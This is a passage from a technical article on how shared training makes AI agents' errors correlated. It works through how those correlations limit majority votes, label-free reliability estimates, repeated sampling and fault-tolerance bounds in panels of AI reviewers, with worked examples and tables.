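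In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) prove a more general version for agents that perceive questions in the same way. Suppose some safe changes and some flawed ones look identical to every model, and 30% of these changes are flawed. Any rule then errs on at least 30% of them, however many models vote. The models' outputs would be the same if 70% were flawed, so no statistic calculated from the outputs can separate a correct consensus from a wrong one.

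Reports alone don't establish how common flaws are. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that if models' errors can depend on one another in any way, the true share of flawed changes could be anything from 0% to 100%. If a method always returns a range, and that range is guaranteed to contain the true share 95% of the time, the method must return the full range from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time. Assuming that flawed changes receive at least as many flags as safe ones doesn't narrow the range, because the flags could still be unrelated to the flaws.

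### What else the lead agent can see

More information settles the dispute only if it would differ depending on whether the three reviewers are right or wrong. A record of their base models would be the same in both cases, because it shows only that the reviewers are related. Berti-Equille found no label-free statistic that reliably distinguishes the two cases.

Provenance does help with a different problem, deciding how much confidence to place in an answer that agents agree on. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, considers two agreeing reports from sources that are each right 70% of the time. The answer is 70% likely to be right if one source copied the other and 84.5% likely if the sources are independent. Without provenance information, a rule has to assign the same confidence in both cases, so it must be off by at least seven percentage points in one of them.

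Bara tested this with a small language model that read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue. A program treated the model's reports as independent and calculated a 95% range for each true figure. With one report, the range contained the true figure 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, it contained the true figure only 26% of the time. Accounting for the shared memo kept the rate between 85% and 94%. With 16 reports on 16 different memos, the range that assumed independence contained the true figure 93% of the time.

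The rate still fell to 85% because the model tended to misread a memo in the same way each time, with a correlation of 0.72 between its reading errors on the same memo. By Bara's estimates, averaging 32 reports reduces the typical error from about 87 to 79, for revenues that average 500, while independent reports would reduce it to about 15. A filter that grouped similar reports responded strongly to how they were written but barely responded to a fourfold change in the number of underlying documents, so comparing wording could not replace knowing which document each report came from.

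Explanations and the results of direct checks can differ between the two cases. One side may cite a line of code that doesn't exist, and an attack on the code either works or fails. But an explanation is still an agent's report, and a model that shares the bloc's blind spot may accept the bloc's mistaken reasoning.

### Assumptions that exclude one case

The lead agent could assume that most reviewers beat chance on contested changes. Three of the four belong to the bloc, so the bloc would be right on more than half of the 20 contested changes, and the lead agent would do better to follow it. But the assumption has to hold for contested changes specifically, since the reviewers beat chance overall in both cases. Even then, the guarantee is weak, because the bloc might be right on only 11 of the 20.

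Without labels, some assumption of this kind is necessary, as the earlier three-agent formula showed, but not sufficient. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) also requires annotators to err independently. Two annotators are then enough to estimate error rates if the cases fall into two groups with different shares of cases whose true answer is yes, and each annotator's error rates are the same in both groups.

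The two cases can be told apart if the agents err independently, but shared training makes that doubtful. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) proves that its label-free estimates of models' reliabilities have a unique solution if the models err independently on each question and their reliabilities don't vary between questions. When these conditions fail, the estimates can be wrong, as the example of the four reviewers shows. If we apply the earlier three-agent formula to two members of the bloc and the fourth reviewer, it rates the two members 100% reliable and the fourth 80%, because the two always agree with each other and agree with the fourth on 80% of changes. If the fourth reviewer was right about the contested changes, these ratings are reversed.

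*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) uses a weaker assumption, requiring models' errors to be independent only after accounting for observed features of each text, such as its complexity. The method can therefore remain valid even if long, confusing documents cause errors in every model. Researchers who use more than three models can also test the assumption. Errors that models share for reasons unrelated to the observed features would still violate it.

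### What labels are worth on contested questions

Labels do differ between the two cases, so even a few are useful. Suppose, in a less extreme case, that one side is right on 70% of contested questions and the other on 30%. The lead agent learns the correct answers to a few contested questions chosen at random, then follows whichever side got more of them right, tossing a coin if they tie.

| Labels | Chance of choosing the worse side | Expected accuracy on other contested questions |
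|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 16% | 63% |
| 9 | 10% | 66% |
| 20 | 3% | 69% |

Accuracy can't exceed 70%, because the lead agent follows one side throughout. If the better side were right 90% of the time, the agent could identify it from five labels more than 99% of the time. If the better side were right only 55% of the time, the agent would pick the worse side about a third of the time even with 20 labels, but that mistake would lower accuracy by only ten percentage points.

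The labels must come from contested questions. If one question in five is contested, 20 labels drawn from all questions will include only about four that help. Each kind of question may need its own labels, since a bloc can be right about Python and wrong about C. Egami and Shin note that methods based on a random sample of correct labels need no assumption about the AI's errors. A few trusted ratings work against hostile majorities for the same reason.

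Labels can also help bound the share of changes that are flawed. Suppose labelled tests show that a team catches at least 80% of flawed changes and passes at least 90% of safe ones, and the team flags 30% of all changes. Chen and colleagues' formula then puts the true share of flawed changes between 22% and 37.5%, regardless of how dependent the reviewers are on one another.

A team often learns the truth only about items that its agents flagged, so it can't tell what they all missed. Chang and Zhang give the example of a conference with 1,000 submissions. Three AI reviewers recommend 200 papers, and human experts accept 120 of those. The other 800 papers might all be acceptable, or none might be, so the AI reviewers may have found anywhere from 13% to 100% of the acceptable papers.

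The overlap between reviewers narrows this range. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer didn't recommend, the first reviewer alone recommended 30, the second alone recommended 30, and both recommended six. If the first two reviewers find papers independently, all three missed about 30 × 30/6, or 150, good papers. If they tend to find the same papers, the number is larger. In either case, the reviewers found at most 44% of the good papers.

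This bound holds even when agents share tendencies, which is unusual for a method that doesn't label a random sample. It fails if the agents specialise, so that a paper found by one reviewer is less likely to be found by another. A random audit works even if they specialise. If experts judged a random 192 of the other 800 papers, the conference could estimate the number missed to within 50, with 95% confidence. The audit wouldn't need to grow if the conference added more AI reviewers.

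### The error floor for votes

Even if every agent beats chance on average, a shared cause can prevent a vote from becoming perfect. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a *Gaussian copula*, a model that links the agents' errors through normally distributed scores. On each question, an agent gets the score

Z = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε

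Here W is the same for every agent, while ε differs between agents. Both are random numbers from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An agent is right if its score is below a cutoff c, so c sets the agent's reliability. For agents that are right 80% of the time, c is 0.84. The number ρ is the *latent correlation*, the correlation between agents' scores rather than between their errors.

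In a very large group, half the agents have an ε below zero, so half the scores are below √ρ × W. A majority is therefore right when √ρ × W is below c and wrong when it is above. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x, then

error floor = Φ(−c/√ρ)

| Latent correlation | Floor if agents are right 80% of the time | Floor if agents are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
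| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.24 | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 13.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.85 | 18.1% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |

Li and Hai estimated these correlations from 174,384 votes in which 28 models approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. Pairs of open-weight models from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.6, and 90% of the measurable values were between 0.24 and 0.85. For agents that are right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 means an ordinary error correlation of about 0.37, close to the 0.39 that Kohli measured. A majority vote among an unlimited number of such agents would still be wrong on about 14% of questions, compared with 20% for one agent.

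Li and Hai gave each pair its own correlation in one version of the model. They fitted this version to half the questions and used it to predict the losses of different groups and voting rules on the other half. It accounted for 97% of the variation in those losses, compared with 84% for a model that assumed independence. Using it to choose how many approvals to require reduced the average loss by 16% relative to a majority vote. More than four-fifths of that reduction came from taking into account the different losses from false approvals and false rejections, and the rest came from modelling the dependence.

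*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proves that no rule using only the votes can get below the error floor given above when both answers are equally likely and errors follow the same pattern for each. In the paper's tests on medical questions, the best group of five models erred 16.3% of the time, compared with about 17% for the best single model.

The lowest error rate a majority vote can reach depends on how the shared cause is distributed. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general result that, in a very large group, the majority is wrong about as often as shared circumstances push the whole group's accuracy below chance. In the Gaussian model, the probability of this is always above zero because W has no upper limit. If it were zero, correlation would slow the vote's progress toward certainty but not stop it.

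In the earlier example of easy and hard questions, lowering accuracy on the hard half from 51% to 49% barely changed the correlation but reversed a very large panel's verdicts on those questions. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) warns that average accuracy and correlation can therefore closely predict the accuracy of small votes but leave uncertain the accuracy that votes approach as they grow larger.

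### Repeated samples from one model

When one model answers the same question many times, in separate runs with random sampling, its answers are independent draws. A vote among them therefore settles on the model's most common answer, which may be wrong.

Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and each of two other answers 10% of the time. A single sample is right 30% of the time. The right answer wins a vote of 30 samples about 10% of the time, and a vote of 100 samples about 1% of the time. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that the chance of any other answer beating the most common one is at most

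(number of possible answers − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2)

where K is the number of samples and γ is the most common answer's lead over the next. With a lead of 0.2 and four possible answers, 200 samples reduce this chance to at most 5.5%.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the resulting limit on accuracy the *modal ceiling*, which is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Taking more samples makes a right answer more likely to appear among them, but the program needs a way to recognise it. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models answered 150 questions 16 times each. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 answers was right 87.7% of the time, so even a perfect method of choosing among the answers could have corrected only 43% of the wrong votes.

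*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested the same prediction with 13 open models and up to 30 samples. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, a single sample was right 34.3% of the time and a vote of five 34.1% of the time. At least one of 30 samples was right on 54.4% of questions. Calculations that treated samples as independent on each question predicted the accuracy of the votes to within half a percentage point on average. The prompts asked for an answer before any reasoning, which probably lowered accuracy.

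Li and Hai also found that repeated samples behaved almost like copies. The samples' median latent correlation was 1.00, and taking a majority vote of three reduced the average loss by only 0.001.

### Joint failure and fault bounds

Byzantine fault tolerance allows a group of seven agents to withstand two faulty members. If a wrong answer counts as a fault, and each agent errs on 10% of questions independently of the others, more than two agents will err on 2.6% of questions.

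Suppose a shared cause makes all seven agents fail together on 5% of questions. On the rest, they err independently, often enough that each agent's overall error rate is still 10%.

| Event | Independent errors | 5% chance of joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| More than two of seven err | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| Most of the seven err | 0.27% | 5.0% |
| All seven err | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 |

The risk of exceeding the fault bound only doubles, but the risk of unanimous error rises 500,000-fold. Requiring all seven agents to agree before approving a change therefore provides far less protection than it appears to. Adding agents doesn't restore that protection. With 31 agents, the bound is ten faults, and independent errors would exceed it about once in 8,000 questions. If the chance of joint failure is unchanged, the risk of exceeding the bound stays at 5%.

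The theorem about fault bounds remains true, since it applies only when at most f agents fail. Shared training affects how often more than f fail, so a designer who sets f by multiplying individual error rates will set it too low.

### What survives shared training

| Guarantee | What it assumes | What survives when agents share training data |
|---|---|---|
| A very large majority is almost always right | Errors are independent, and each agent beats chance on every question | The majority is right on questions where shared causes leave the group above chance |
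| The odds rule picks the more probable answer | Errors are independent, and reliabilities are known | A vote with corrected weights, if the dependence is the same whichever answer is true |
| Agents' answers reveal their reliabilities without labels | At least three agents err independently, and most beat chance | Reliable estimates only if recorded features account for the shared errors |
| Counting a bloc once stops it from outvoting everyone else | Provenance or patterns of agreement identify the bloc | The limit on the bloc's influence, which lowers accuracy if the bloc is usually right |
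| Repeated samples settle on one answer | Samples are independent on each question, and one answer is the most common | The whole guarantee, but the answer may be wrong |
| 3f + 1 agents can agree despite f faulty ones | No more than f agents fail | Agreement among agents that follow the protocol, but not a correct answer |
| The median stays within the range of honest reports | Fewer than half the reports are hostile | The whole guarantee, but the honest reports may all be wrong in the same direction |
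| Overlap gives a minimum number of missed items | Agents tend to find the same items | The whole guarantee, unless agents specialise |
| Random labels show which side is right more often | The labels are correct and come from the same kind of contested question | The whole guarantee, with an error rate that depends on the number of labels |
| A direct check settles the claim | The check is accurate and doesn't share the agents' error | The whole guarantee for an accurate test or proof checker, but less protection from another language model |
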